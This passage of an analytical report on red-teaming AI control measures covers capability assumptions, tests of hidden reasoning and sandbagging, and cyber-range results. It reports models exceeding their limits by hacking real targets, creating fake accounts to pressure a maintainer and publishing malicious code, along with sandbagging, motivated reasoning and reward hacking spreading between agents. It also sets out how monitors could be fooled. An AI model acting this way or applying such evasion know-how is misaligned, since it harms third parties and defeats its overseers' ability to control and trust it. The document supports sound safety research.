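Shlegeris's first reason is that a model may have these abilities and safeguards can still contain it. It could learn about the safeguards from news reports and published papers in its training data. Its developer may also teach it about the company's software so it can do its job. It will notice some safeguards because they interfere with its work, and it can guess at others. He compares this to Kerckhoffs's principle, but adds that developers may control what a model learns much better than the United States controlled what reached the Kremlin.

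Planning may not require much hidden thought either. Shlegeris estimates that a very bright person who knows some game theory could often find, in less than an hour, a nearly optimal strategy against the safeguards Shlegeris expects. He is much less sure about models' ability to find common signals. He suspects that researchers could train this ability, but he sees no obvious reason why ordinary training would produce it. Developers might also accidentally make skilled schemers more likely, because training a model not to scheme may mainly eliminate scheming that is easy to spot.

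Another reason is that most of these abilities are hard to measure. For example, if defeating a set of safeguards takes only two or three insights, evaluators run out of new questions for testing strategic skill as soon as the model has learned those insights.

Assuming the abilities also makes for a simpler test, with one plan and one success rate. If developers could argue that their model lacks this or that ability, they might pick the most flattering of several weak experiments, deliberately or by accident. Suppose that each of five experiments has a 20% chance of making a dangerous model look safe. The chance that at least one of them does is

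1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67%.

A regulator could also specify the simpler test in advance, and developers would find it harder to game.

### Where the assumptions mislead

Shlegeris doesn't think most of the risk from misaligned AI comes from models with all six abilities. The first models capable of causing a catastrophe may well be less competent and less consistent. Models with all six may follow, and he expects later ones to be far too powerful for these methods. He therefore thinks researchers should assume all six abilities in only about half of control research.

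Conservative assumptions can also make useful safeguards look useless. Suppose a developer has one copy of a model check another's work. In a test that assumes the copies always collude, the check catches nothing. But if there is a 50% chance that they can't or won't collude, and an honest checker catches 80% of harmful acts, the check would remove 40% of the risk for little more than the cost of running the second copy. Shlegeris proposes spending most of the effort on the conservative tests, then using judgement to give such techniques some extra credit.

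A model could not plausibly do some of this planning unaided. In one study, researchers needed a complicated numerical method, running on graphics processors, to work out how often a scheming model should attack. Shlegeris finds it "basically absurd" to think the model could solve the same problem on its own. He still defends assuming that the model uses the best available strategy, because a tester has to assume some strategy and he knows of no other choice as principled.

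A red team can reduce both problems by repeating the analysis with one ability removed at a time. If removing the common signal cuts the estimated risk in half, it is worth examining whether a model could realistically have that ability. The team can skip that question for the perfectly calculated attack rate if removing it barely changes the estimate.

The amount of practice a red team gets can also decide the result. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), an April report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test of one part of the system that checks the model's training for cheating. The testers had the model rewrite records of cheating that the checker reliably flagged, to make them look less suspicious. With one try at each, the model never brought a type of cheating below the level that counts as a severe problem. When it had up to 50 tries and could see the checker's reasoning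 between rounds, it succeeded with about 40% of the types.

Anthropic considers the second condition unrealistically adversarial because it doesn't train its models against this checker. A deployed model would get that much practice only if it could see the checker's verdicts. A red team should therefore decide how much practice to allow based on what the model can access, and ask the developer to show that the model can't access the verdicts.

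### Measuring what a model can hide

Anthropic combined assumption and measurement differently from Redwood. It accepted that Mythos Preview might be able to do every task in the company's six risk scenarios if it had enough computing time, no monitoring and the freedom to fail and try again. It relied instead on limits to the model's covert capabilities, meaning its ability to undermine evaluation and oversight without being noticed.

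| Ability | What Anthropic tested | Result | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque reasoning | Maths problems, with the model's written reasoning replaced by a paraphrase | No loss of performance | "Fairly strong reason" to think it is much less capable when it has to hide its reasoning |
| Secret keeping | Hidden side tasks under monitoring; guarding a password in long conversations | Undetected success on one set rose from about 0% to 3.8% when the model wrote long reasoning; password not reliably kept | Moderate confidence that monitoring will be reliable in most situations |
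| Careful and decisive action | Attempting only side tasks it is confident about; acting at a set low rate | About 35% success on the single task it attempted; no success at the low rate in realistic conditions | "Some evidence" that it can't do either reliably |
| Sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) | Comparison with earlier models; reading of transcripts | One case of deliberately submitting a worse result | Moderate confidence that it didn't undermine the other tests, but less than for earlier models |

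The paraphrasing test checks whether the model hides information in the exact wording of its reasoning. If it did, a paraphrase would destroy the information and the model would get more problems wrong. The model didn't get more problems wrong, at least in mathematics. The written reasoning could still be incomplete, and Anthropic has little confidence that any leading model gives a full and accurate account of how it reasons.

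Its narrower claim is that if a model leaves a subject out of its written reasoning, it has to think about that subject within the calculation that produces each new piece of text, which limits how many steps it can take. Models get some benefit from writing meaningless filler such as "1 2 3", so they can do some unseen work as they write it. But this work happens almost entirely in parallel, which makes it much weaker than step-by-step reasoning. Some harmful behaviour, such as subtle underperformance, may not need many steps.

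A training error adds to the uncertainty. In about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, the software that assigned rewards had access to the model's written reasoning. This could have taught the model to write reasoning that looks good. Anthropic doesn't know whether the error had a significant effect.

How much a 3.8% success rate matters depends on what happens after a failure. If failures go unnoticed and each attempt is independent, a model has an even chance of succeeding at least once in 18 attempts. If the developer notices the first failure and suspends the model, the chance stays at 3.8%. The rate could also be higher outside the test. Anthropic had to put the secret task in the model's instructions, and a model may be more likely to mention a task given that way than an aim it acquired in training.

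The 35% figure, which looks more worrying, comes from one task. When Anthropic gave the model the same cautious instructions on a second set of tasks, it attempted fewer of them and still succeeded less often on those it attempted. These results are poor evidence that the model can recognise a good opportunity.

In the test of rare actions, two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, could act at a set rate when the testers gave them an obvious source of randomness and a way to use it. Mythos Preview did worse. In more realistic conditions, every model's rate fell to zero, even though the test let them reason openly about the decision, which a scheming model couldn't do under monitoring.

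### Why a low score proves little

A model can't easily fake an ability it lacks, so a high score is good evidence that it has the ability. A low score could come from a model that is incapable or from one that is sandbagging. The more often a capable model would hide a covert ability, the less a low score should reduce a developer's suspicion that the model has it.

| Chance that a capable model hides the ability | Suspicion after a low score |
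|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 90% | 18% |
| 100% | 20% |

In the last row, the developer learns nothing from the test. A control argument is about what would happen if the model were scheming, so the developer has to use the figure for a scheming model, which has a motive to hide its abilities. Evidence that models in general rarely sandbag doesn't justify using the top row.

Anthropic gives two reasons for doubting that Mythos Preview sandbagged its tests of covert abilities. On the hidden side tasks, the model did somewhat better than its predecessors, and it would have been difficult to fake such a plausible improvement without leaving any sign in its written reasoning. Anthropic also ran one set of side tasks on a version trained to comply with harmful requests, which did slightly worse than the original, so the low scores probably didn't come from reluctance to do harm. But Opus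 4.6 did better than Mythos Preview on the password and rare-action tests, which surprised Anthropic. Anthropic also found one case, though a minor one, in which Mythos Preview did sandbag. The model had several suspiciously good answers to a research task and chose a worse one to look less suspicious.

Developers can try to overcome sandbagging by training a model on the task itself, so that it performs as well as it can. Shlegeris describes how this can overstate or understate the model's ability. It understates the ability if the model keeps holding back, or if it never performs well enough at first to start improving. To avoid this, testers need high-quality demonstrations, a gradual increase in difficulty, and tasks on which they can recognise good performance.

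Training a model before testing it overstates its ability if the training teaches it something new, because the test then measures how well the model can learn the task, not how well it could do the task beforehand. Testers can reduce this error by using many varied tasks and keeping the training tasks separate from the test tasks, so that memorising a few patterns doesn't help.

Several abilities on Shlegeris's list are hard to measure by training the model to use them. A neural network can easily learn to do something once in 10,000 times, so this training would probably succeed and reveal nothing about the original model. Secret keeping has the same problem. Anthropic expects that training a model against a monitor that reads its reasoning would make the results unrealistically good, so it did no special training for its secret-keeping tests. As a result, it can't rule out sandbagging.

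Anthropic suggests training a hidden goal into a model and then checking whether the model reveals it during ordinary work. The instructions would contain no secret, and nothing would mark the exercise as a test.

A model's skill at carrying out a particular harmful task is easier to measure than its skill at planning, because testers can generate many different examples, check whether the model succeeded and keep some examples back for the final test. This is a good reason to measure execution even where testers have to assume planning ability.

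### How quickly a measured ability goes out of date

Even a sound measurement of what models can do is soon out of date. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated company networks, which a model has to take over without human help. The first of these tests, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours to complete it. No model had completed it until Mythos Preview did in April 2026.

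| Reported in 2026 | Model | Network | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Newer version of Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Newer version of Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
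| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The May results in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* show that a model's abilities can change while its product name stays the same. Ten runs are too few to be sure that the newer version of Mythos Preview was better at The Last Ones, but it also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before.

The December network was harder, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI took five months to build it and expected it to hold much longer than it did, as Constantin reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, so AISI can be 95% confident that the model's success rate under those conditions is at least 78%.

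A fixed time limit would have given a misleading picture within one generation of models. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra, and took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. A 24-hour limit would have cut off at least half of the older model's successful runs, while at least half of the newer model's would have finished with more than eight hours to spare. RAND's amateur attacker has a budget of $1,000, enough for five median runs by the newer model, though an amateur wouldn't have the version that AISI tested.

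Limits on how much text a model can read and write can mislead in the same way. For its shorter hacking tasks, AISI allows a model 2.5 million tokens, which are small pieces of text. It keeps the limit low to compare models over time, and warns that the low limit understates what they can do. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times that limit.

A red team could add a margin for expected progress, but the rate of progress has also been hard to predict. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised that estimate to 4.7 months. Over a year, the first rate multiplies the length by 2.8 and the second by 5.9. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

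These results are weak evidence about covert abilities, because none of the tests showed whether a model could go unnoticed on a network that somebody is watching. AISI ran its earlier networks without active defenders or penalties for setting off alarms, and gave the models network access from the start. Zero Energy had automated protection, but no people or AI systems responded to the attacks. The network was also small, with no real users or cloud services, and a configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended.

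AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes these as training and filters that usually stop a model from helping with hacking or limit how much it helps. The results therefore overstate what a member of the public could do with the released model. The condition is more realistic for a scheming model, because a model that is trying to break in won't refuse to hack. Filters outside the model might still stop it, so a red team should test those separately.

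### A worked ability profile

Suppose a developer wants to use 2,000 copies of a new model as programmers on its internal code. The copies have no internet access and can't message each other. Before testing the safeguards, the red team decides, for each ability, whether to assume the model has it, measure it and add a margin, or exclude it.

| Ability | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing the safeguards | Assumed | The copies could find descriptions in documents or code, and no test can show everything they have inferred |
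| Knowing the type of task | Assumed | They do similar work every day |
| Knowing the exact test tasks | Excluded | The developer picks them at random after the red team has finished its plan |
| Planning | Assumed | The necessary planning may take only an hour of hidden thought |
| Following a common plan | Assumed | The copies have the same training |
| Finding a common signal | Assumed, with a second result that leaves it out | The evidence is thin, and the assumption makes copies worthless as reviewers |
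| Misbehaving at a chosen low rate | Assumed | A model could hide the ability, and training would teach it |
| Breaking into computers it can reach | Assumed | Leading models now solve AISI's hardest network in every completed run |
| Carrying out the harmful act unnoticed | Measured with a margin | Testers can train the model on varied examples and check the results on new ones |
| Practising against the monitor | Excluded | The copies never see its verdicts |
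| Using the internet | Excluded | The developer blocks it |
| Guessing encryption keys | Excluded | No realistic amount of computing power could search through 128-bit keys |

A red team might have measured a model's ability to break into computers at the start of 2026, but a test can no longer show the limit of that ability when the model succeeds every time. Thesis9 reports that AISI therefore describes its December results as "a floor, not a ceiling". Until somebody builds a harder test, the red team has to assume that the model can break into computers.

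The red team should estimate how often the model could carry out the harmful act unnoticed. Suppose the team trains the model to carry out the plan, and it succeeds unnoticed in 4 of 100 new tasks. The true rate could be as high as about 9%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. The model may also have held back during training. If the red team thinks that training could have brought out as little as half of the model's ability, it should double the 9% to 18%, and might round it up to 20%. The 9% is calculated from the test results, but the doubling is a judgement, so the red team should record it separately for others to challenge.

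The margin covers only the version that the red team tested. If the developer retrains the model or lets it run longer, the red team has to repeat the measurement, because either change could raise the success rate by more than the margin allows.

The red team should also check the exclusions about access, because configuration errors gave models unplanned access both in Zero Energy and in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. It should try to reach the internet and the monitor's verdicts from the account that the copies will use. If it can reach either one, it has to change that row from excluded to assumed until the developer has removed the access.

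## What intent should red teams assume?

A red team that tests safeguards against theft or sabotage should assume that the model is hostile, because nobody can yet verify a model's aims. But that assumption doesn't cover every kind of harm. In the incidents that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute investigated in 2026, models did damage while trying to finish a task. A test designed around a patient saboteur can miss that kind of damage.

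### Four explanations for a deleted backup

Suppose a model working for a company deletes the only backup of a customer database. It may have made an honest error, such as confusing two files with similar names. It may have been overzealous, ignoring signs that the backup mattered because it needed the disk space to finish a job. It may have harmful aims that appear only in some contexts, such as when it reads that the company plans to replace it. Or it may have deleted the backup to further a stable hidden aim shared by all its copies.

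The company loses the same data in each case, but the explanations lead to different predictions about what the model will do next.

| Explanation | When it causes harm | Concealment | Response to being watched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | Mostly on confusing or difficult tasks, however much is at stake | None | No change, but the model stops when someone corrects it |
| Overzealousness | Mostly when the permitted methods fail | May deceive people who stand in the way of the task | Little change unless someone blocks the action |
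| Harmful aims in some contexts | Almost never outside those contexts | Possible within them | Depends on whether signs of monitoring are part of the context |
| Stable hidden aim | Rarely, when an opportunity is worth the risk | Consistent, including during tests | Good behaviour until the model expects to escape notice |

The categories overlap, since overzealousness also depends on context. They differ in whether the harm helps the model finish its assigned task.

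Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) similarly distinguishes context-dependent from pervasive misalignment, and treats misalignment that Anthropic already knows about as a third category. It argues that unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. But it rates Anthropic's safeguards as only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe from pervasive misalignment, compared with "likely" for the other two categories.

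### What Mythos 5 did when it knew the target was real

In a July 2026 exercise, AISI had Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 try to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the filters that usually limit hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

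Mythos 5 had called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. If it believed they were, the attack might have been an honest mistake. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that in August AISI was still unsure "to what extent it believed it was in a fictional test scenario".

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined this for AISI by changing the information given to the model. During a long task, a model's earlier work is usually condensed into a summary, from which the model continues. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, or that the internet was real.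 They then let the model continue in a simulation with no internet access. Separately, they asked it whether the attack would harm anyone.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope, but with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

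If the behavior were an honest error, it should have stopped once the model had the facts. The explicit ban worked in 22 of 25 runs, which fits a model trying to finish its task better than it fits one trying to hurt the maintainer. But a model with a hidden aim might also obey such an order to avoid suspicion.

Järviniemi and colleagues also catalogued 15 kinds of invalid justification in models' answers about the maintainer, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 sometimes cited dates in 2026 as a sign that the environment was fake, although it was 2026. It also argued that a genuine exercise would never involve attacking an outsider, so the maintainer couldn't be an outsider. Random mistakes would have supported both conclusions. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and think the motive was probably to complete the task, though they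 admit this is difficult to analyse.

Anthropic replayed the same run without real internet access. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), a news summary of Anthropic's findings, reports that the model began the attack in 83% of replays from early points. The rate fell to 13% when Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention possible harm to real people. Once the attack had begun, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, or 5% when the transcript made clear that the developers were real. Anthropic suggests a kind of "momentum" as an explanation.

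Momentum might explain why the 16 clarifications had so little effect in AISI's experiment, since the model received them when it was about to submit the code. But the two experiments also differed in what they changed, as Anthropic's early edit put a doubt into the model's own reasoning, while AISI's edits added facts to a summary.

If a model is more likely to continue bad behavior than to start it, a red team that always starts the model on a fresh task will underestimate the danger. AISI found a similar difference in its tests for sabotage of safety research. Neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 started any sabotage spontaneously, but Mythos Preview continued sabotage that was already under way at roughly twice the rate of Opus 4.6.

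### Eight models in the same situation

To see whether the incident was isolated, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated exercises and ran eight models through them several times. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. When a model didn't try, they read its written reasoning to see why.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for holding back |
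|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but only Opus 5.5 mainly gave the harm or the rules as its reason for not attacking. A more capable model with GPT-5.5's inclinations might attack more often because it could overcome more obstacles. A red team that recorded only the scores would mistake a lack of ability for a lack of intent.

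The lower rates of newer Anthropic models are also hard to interpret, because those models suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2% of runs. They may have better aims or be better at recognising when they are being tested. GPT-6 Astra poses a different problem, because in 89% of runs it wrote that its tools were returning fabricated results. It may have concluded that its attacks could not hurt anyone, but they broke the rules of the exercise either way.

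Other tests of the same models gave very different rates. In Anthropic's simulations of earlier incidents, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 misbehaved about 30% of the time. AISI's rates were 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. The tests used different situations and counted different actions, so both sets of rates may be right. But a developer who treated either set as the models' general propensity to misbehave could be wrong by a factor of 30 to 100.

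Even a comparison between two models can change with the situation. Before release, Anthropic had rated Mythos 5's behaviour as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's. In AISI's exercises, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code more than seven times as often as Opus 4.8 did. Opus 4.8 reached its text limit in 153 of 200 runs, which could have cut some attacks short and may explain part of the gap. Anthropic has since acknowledged that before release it had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution.

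These results show that harmful behaviour can depend strongly on context, but not whether the context brings out a harmful aim or makes a model more desperate to finish its task.

### Anthropic's separate incidents

The four incidents in Anthropic's own cybersecurity tests were separate from AISI's. A configuration error had exposed the real internet in Anthropic's tests, whereas AISI had provided access on purpose. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also stresses this difference. In September, Anthropic published a detailed assessment of three of its four incidents, and the models' behaviour differed a good deal.

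Opus 4.7 came closest to an honest error. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, partly because the company shared its name with the fictional target. It attacked the company in four runs, and during the incident it downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. When Anthropic replayed parts of the incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Better information would have prevented some of the damage, although a careful model would have checked first.

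An unreleased research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. It stopped its attack as soon as it discovered the mistake. That run alone looks like another honest error, but the model continued the attack in most of Anthropic's replays, so it may have been luck that it stopped in the original run.

The most worrying model was Mythos 5, which published harmful code on PyPI, a public library of Python software, and 15 systems installed it. In replays, evidence that the environment was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic attributes this behavior to biased reasoning and recklessness in pursuit of the task.

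Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight in these incidents. This is evidence against a stable hidden aim in those runs, but weaker evidence about the models in general, because a scheming model would have little to gain from revealing itself during a hacking exercise. Mythos 5 did deceive people in AISI's test, but those people were obstacles to reaching its target, and an overzealous model would be expected to deceive them too.

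One finding suggests that Mythos 5 responds to being watched. When questioned afterwards, it was more willing to admit possible harm if Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see its answers. A scheming model might do this, but so might a model that had only learned to avoid statements that look bad.

Järviniemi and colleagues cite similar incidents involving models from OpenAI, Meta and Google. By September 2026, OpenAI had published notices about three incidents (involving Hugging Face, DSEwiki and RubyGems) and nine other reports of misalignment.

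A list of incidents can't provide a rate unless somebody also counts the runs in which nothing happened. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet and found six runs, which made up its first three incidents. That is about one run in 23,500. In AISI's exercise, Mythos 5 went out of scope in about one run in five. The models and tasks were different, so the figures don't show which tests were more dangerous, but they show why a rate means little without a description of the situation.

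### When cheating spreads between copies

Copies of a model can also misbehave together without sharing a hidden aim. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test, which only forbidden code could pass. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the faulty test. In the first of 17 experiments, 7% of agents working alone cheated.

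Agents in teams could see a record of their teammates' submissions. Of those who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Even without an example, one sentence stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted led 30 of 68 agents to cheat, compared with 4 of 68 when that sentence was absent. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time.

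Although 94% of a model's copies cheated, the cheating mostly didn't survive a fresh start, as it should have if the copies shared a stable aim. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time if they stayed in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, not much higher than the 32%.

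Vaid also connected 256 agents in networks where each could see the work of six neighbours. On the first problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On the second, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

These results can't distinguish overzealousness from harmful behaviour that depends on context, because they fit both. An accepted cheat suggests to an agent that cheating is allowed, and it also shows the agent how to pass a test that it couldn't otherwise pass. Copies may fail together because they read the same record, even if they have no common plan. A red team that only tests each copy alone would miss this.

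### Does being watched deter a model?

Some safeguards rely on deterrence, which assumes a covert adversary, one that cheats only when the chance of being caught is low enough. Monitoring can deter a model only if the model knows about it, expects a consequence it wants to avoid, and considers that consequence before acting.

Many of Vaid's agents didn't behave that way. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats. Yet 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, which the record nearly always marked as rejected. An agent that weighed the odds would have cheated only if rejection had almost no downside. That may have been true here, so the experiment doesn't rule out that a heavier penalty would deter cheating.

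Reminding agents of the rule was more effective than rejecting the cheats. With one cheater in the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody said anything, 12 did when an honest agent posted a warning about the faulty test and the rule, and 2 did when there were two warnings. Warnings were much less effective once a cheat had been officially approved. In another experiment, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning when the record marked the earlier cheat as accepted, compared with 20% when the record had no label.

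Signs of being watched may have more effect on other models. Järviniemi and colleagues found that models that suspected their alignment was being tested generally didn't attack. Visible monitoring might also deter such a model in deployment, but its good behaviour would then be little evidence of how it would act if it thought the monitor was off.

A developer can't rely on deterrence for a model that doesn't consider whether anyone is watching, so the developer needs safeguards that block unwanted actions. In Anthropic's tests, new live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviours seen in its incidents. Monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the PyPI incident, because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Mythos 5 could have got past those monitors without intending to mislead them.

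### The case for assuming hostility

Developers have already misjudged why their models did harm. In July, Anthropic said that its models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. AISI's experiments support that caution. Mythos 5 often continued the attack in situations where it said, when asked separately, that attacking would harm a real person.

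AISI notes that testing alignment is much harder than testing ability, because testers must find out whether a model will misbehave when it gets the chance. A model that recognises the test makes this harder still. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The share was higher in scenarios about resisting shutdown or working with a lot of autonomy, where a clean result would be most reassuring.

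Incidents are also a poor guide to whether scheming is rare. A model with a stable hidden aim would avoid causing incidents until it had a good chance of success, so a developer would see roughly the same thing whether or not such a model existed: many careless accidents and no clear case of scheming. Any estimate of the chance that a model is hostile would be little better than a guess, so multiplying it by the chance that the model would succeed would not give a reliable estimate of the risk.

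Assuming hostility also avoids arguments about motive when a developer can use one safeguard that works against every kind of model. A network with no route to the internet stops confused, overzealous and hostile models alike, so the developer doesn't need to know which kind it has. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have occurred if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

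### Damage that a strategic attacker would avoid

The usual argument for assuming hostile intent is that a design that survives a hostile model will also survive a careless one. This is often true in cryptography, because a proof covers every strategy within the attacker's limits, including foolish ones. But a red team can't try every strategy. It tests the best attack it can find, so it may never test the safeguards against the clumsy actions a good attacker would reject.

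Suppose a company has a model clean up 10,000 databases a month, and the model deletes the wrong records in one job out of 200. That makes 50 accidents a month. If each costs $2,000 to fix, the company loses $100,000 a month, or $1.2 million a year.

A strategic attacker would cause none of this damage, because 50 conspicuous deletions a month would get the model suspended before it could do anything it cared about. A red team playing that attacker would probably plan a single covert attack on the company's most important database. The company might respond by requiring a second person to approve every change to that database. If 1% of the jobs involve that database, and accidents are equally likely in every job, the new rule would prevent at most one accident every two months.

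The company could handle accidents better by keeping deleted records for 30 days so that staff could restore them. This could save most of the $1.2 million, but it would do little against a hostile model that also had permission to delete the stored copies. The company needs both measures, and the test for sabotage would have shown the need for only one.

Opus 4.7's attack on the wrong company did damage that a strategic attacker would have little reason to cause. Deleting the company's records gained the model nothing except progress on an exercise it had misunderstood.

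Accidents can also help a saboteur. Staff who deal with 50 mistaken deletions a month may assume that a deliberate 51st is a mistake too. A developer who leaves ordinary errors unfixed because they aren't hostile therefore makes hostile acts harder to recognise.

Tests for carelessness have the opposite weakness. An exercise with no permitted solution is good at revealing overzealousness, but a patient schemer could pass it by reporting that the task was impossible. Opus 5.5 made no attempt to deliver malicious code in 300 runs of AISI's exercises. If the runs were independent, the true rate of such attempts in similar exercises is probably below 1%. This is good evidence against overzealousness in that setting, though the model may have recognised the test. It is almost no evidence about whether the model has a stable hidden aim.

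### Testing for more than one kind of intent

A red team can match the intent it assumes to the harm it is testing for. When the developer with 2,000 copies of a model working as programmers tests for theft of the model's weights or sabotage of the monitor, its red team should assume that every copy shares a stable hidden aim. Those harms may be impossible to undo, and a model that intended them would have good reason to hide its intentions during testing.

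For damage to files and to other people's systems, the team should also measure what the model does when it isn't told to be hostile. The evidence from 2026 suggests including tasks with no permitted solution, runs that start halfway through a task that is already going wrong, and runs in which some copies of the model see that a colleague's forbidden shortcut was accepted. Starting halfway matters because a model that wouldn't begin an attack may still continue one.

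A red team can look for harmful aims that appear only in some contexts by repeating a task with one detail changed, for example by adding a message that says the company will soon replace the model. The team can't try every possible detail, so if it finds no harmful aims, that result applies only to the contexts it tested.

The team should also interrupt some runs with a correction and record what the model does next. In AISI's experiment, models that stopped attacking typically did not undo their earlier actions against the maintainer, so the team should check whether the model repairs the damage or at least reports it. If the model carries on after a clear correction, a warning won't be enough, and the developer will need a safeguard that blocks the action.

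## How does the assumed adversary support or weaken a safety case?

A red team's results support a safety case only if the case assumes the same adversary that the team played. A developer can argue that a model is unable to cause serious harm, that it is unwilling to, or that safeguards would stop it. Each argument makes a different assumption about the model.

| Argument | What it grants the model | What the developer has to show | How it can fail |
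|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | Hostile aims | The model lacks an ability that the harm requires | The model hid the ability or has since acquired it |
| Unwillingness | The ability to cause harm | The model has no aim that would lead it to | The model hid the aim or acts on it only in situations nobody tested |
| Control | Hostile aims, and the abilities the red team assumed | Safeguards prevent the harm anyway | The model is more capable than the red team assumed, or works where the safeguards don't reach |

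An inability argument is convincing when the model falls far short of what the harm requires. If a model can't finish a simple program, for example, the argument holds whatever the model's aims are. But it weakens as models improve and people check less of their work. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic considered catastrophic sabotage very unlikely if models couldn't reliably do complex technical tasks and people were heavily involved in reviewing their work. If models routinely did such tasks with very little oversight, as senior technical staff do, Anthropic considered the harm "highly plausible", depending on the models' goals and how closely people monitored them.

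An unwillingness argument could in principle cover a model of any ability. But it gives no reason to expect safety if the evidence about the model's aims is wrong, and Pistillo and Stix knew of no evaluation that could guarantee good intentions.

A control argument allows for a model with bad intentions, but it applies only where the safeguards are running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes eleven months of exchanges. Those filters are meant to stop people misusing a model, not to contain a scheming one, but a similar gap in safeguards would undermine a control argument.

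Anthropic's pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4 was the first safety case from a leading developer to address this kind of misalignment. It took six months and required information from hundreds of people. Bowman (2025) writes in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that the traditional division into capability, alignment and control proved inadequate for today's models, which can already "do a lot of quite scary things" when nobody monitors them.

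Developers therefore combine the arguments, but the combination may be weaker than it looks. Suppose a developer makes three arguments: the model failed tests of secrecy, so it can't keep a secret; nobody has seen signs of a hostile aim, so the model has none; and monitoring exposed the red team's attacks, so it would expose the model's. A model that can hide its abilities, aims and attacks would defeat all three arguments at once.

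A safety case is weaker if its steps assume different adversaries, since each step may then assume whichever one it handles best. A reviewer can look for this weakness by following one consistent adversary, like those the IAEA's analysts describe, through the whole case.

### How Anthropic divided up the risk

In its August 2026 report, Anthropic combined the three arguments in one calculation. It concentrated on Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model called Model 2. Anthropic listed eight ways in which a misaligned model inside a powerful organisation could contribute to a catastrophe, and divided the total risk into five parts:

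- misalignment that Anthropic already knows about
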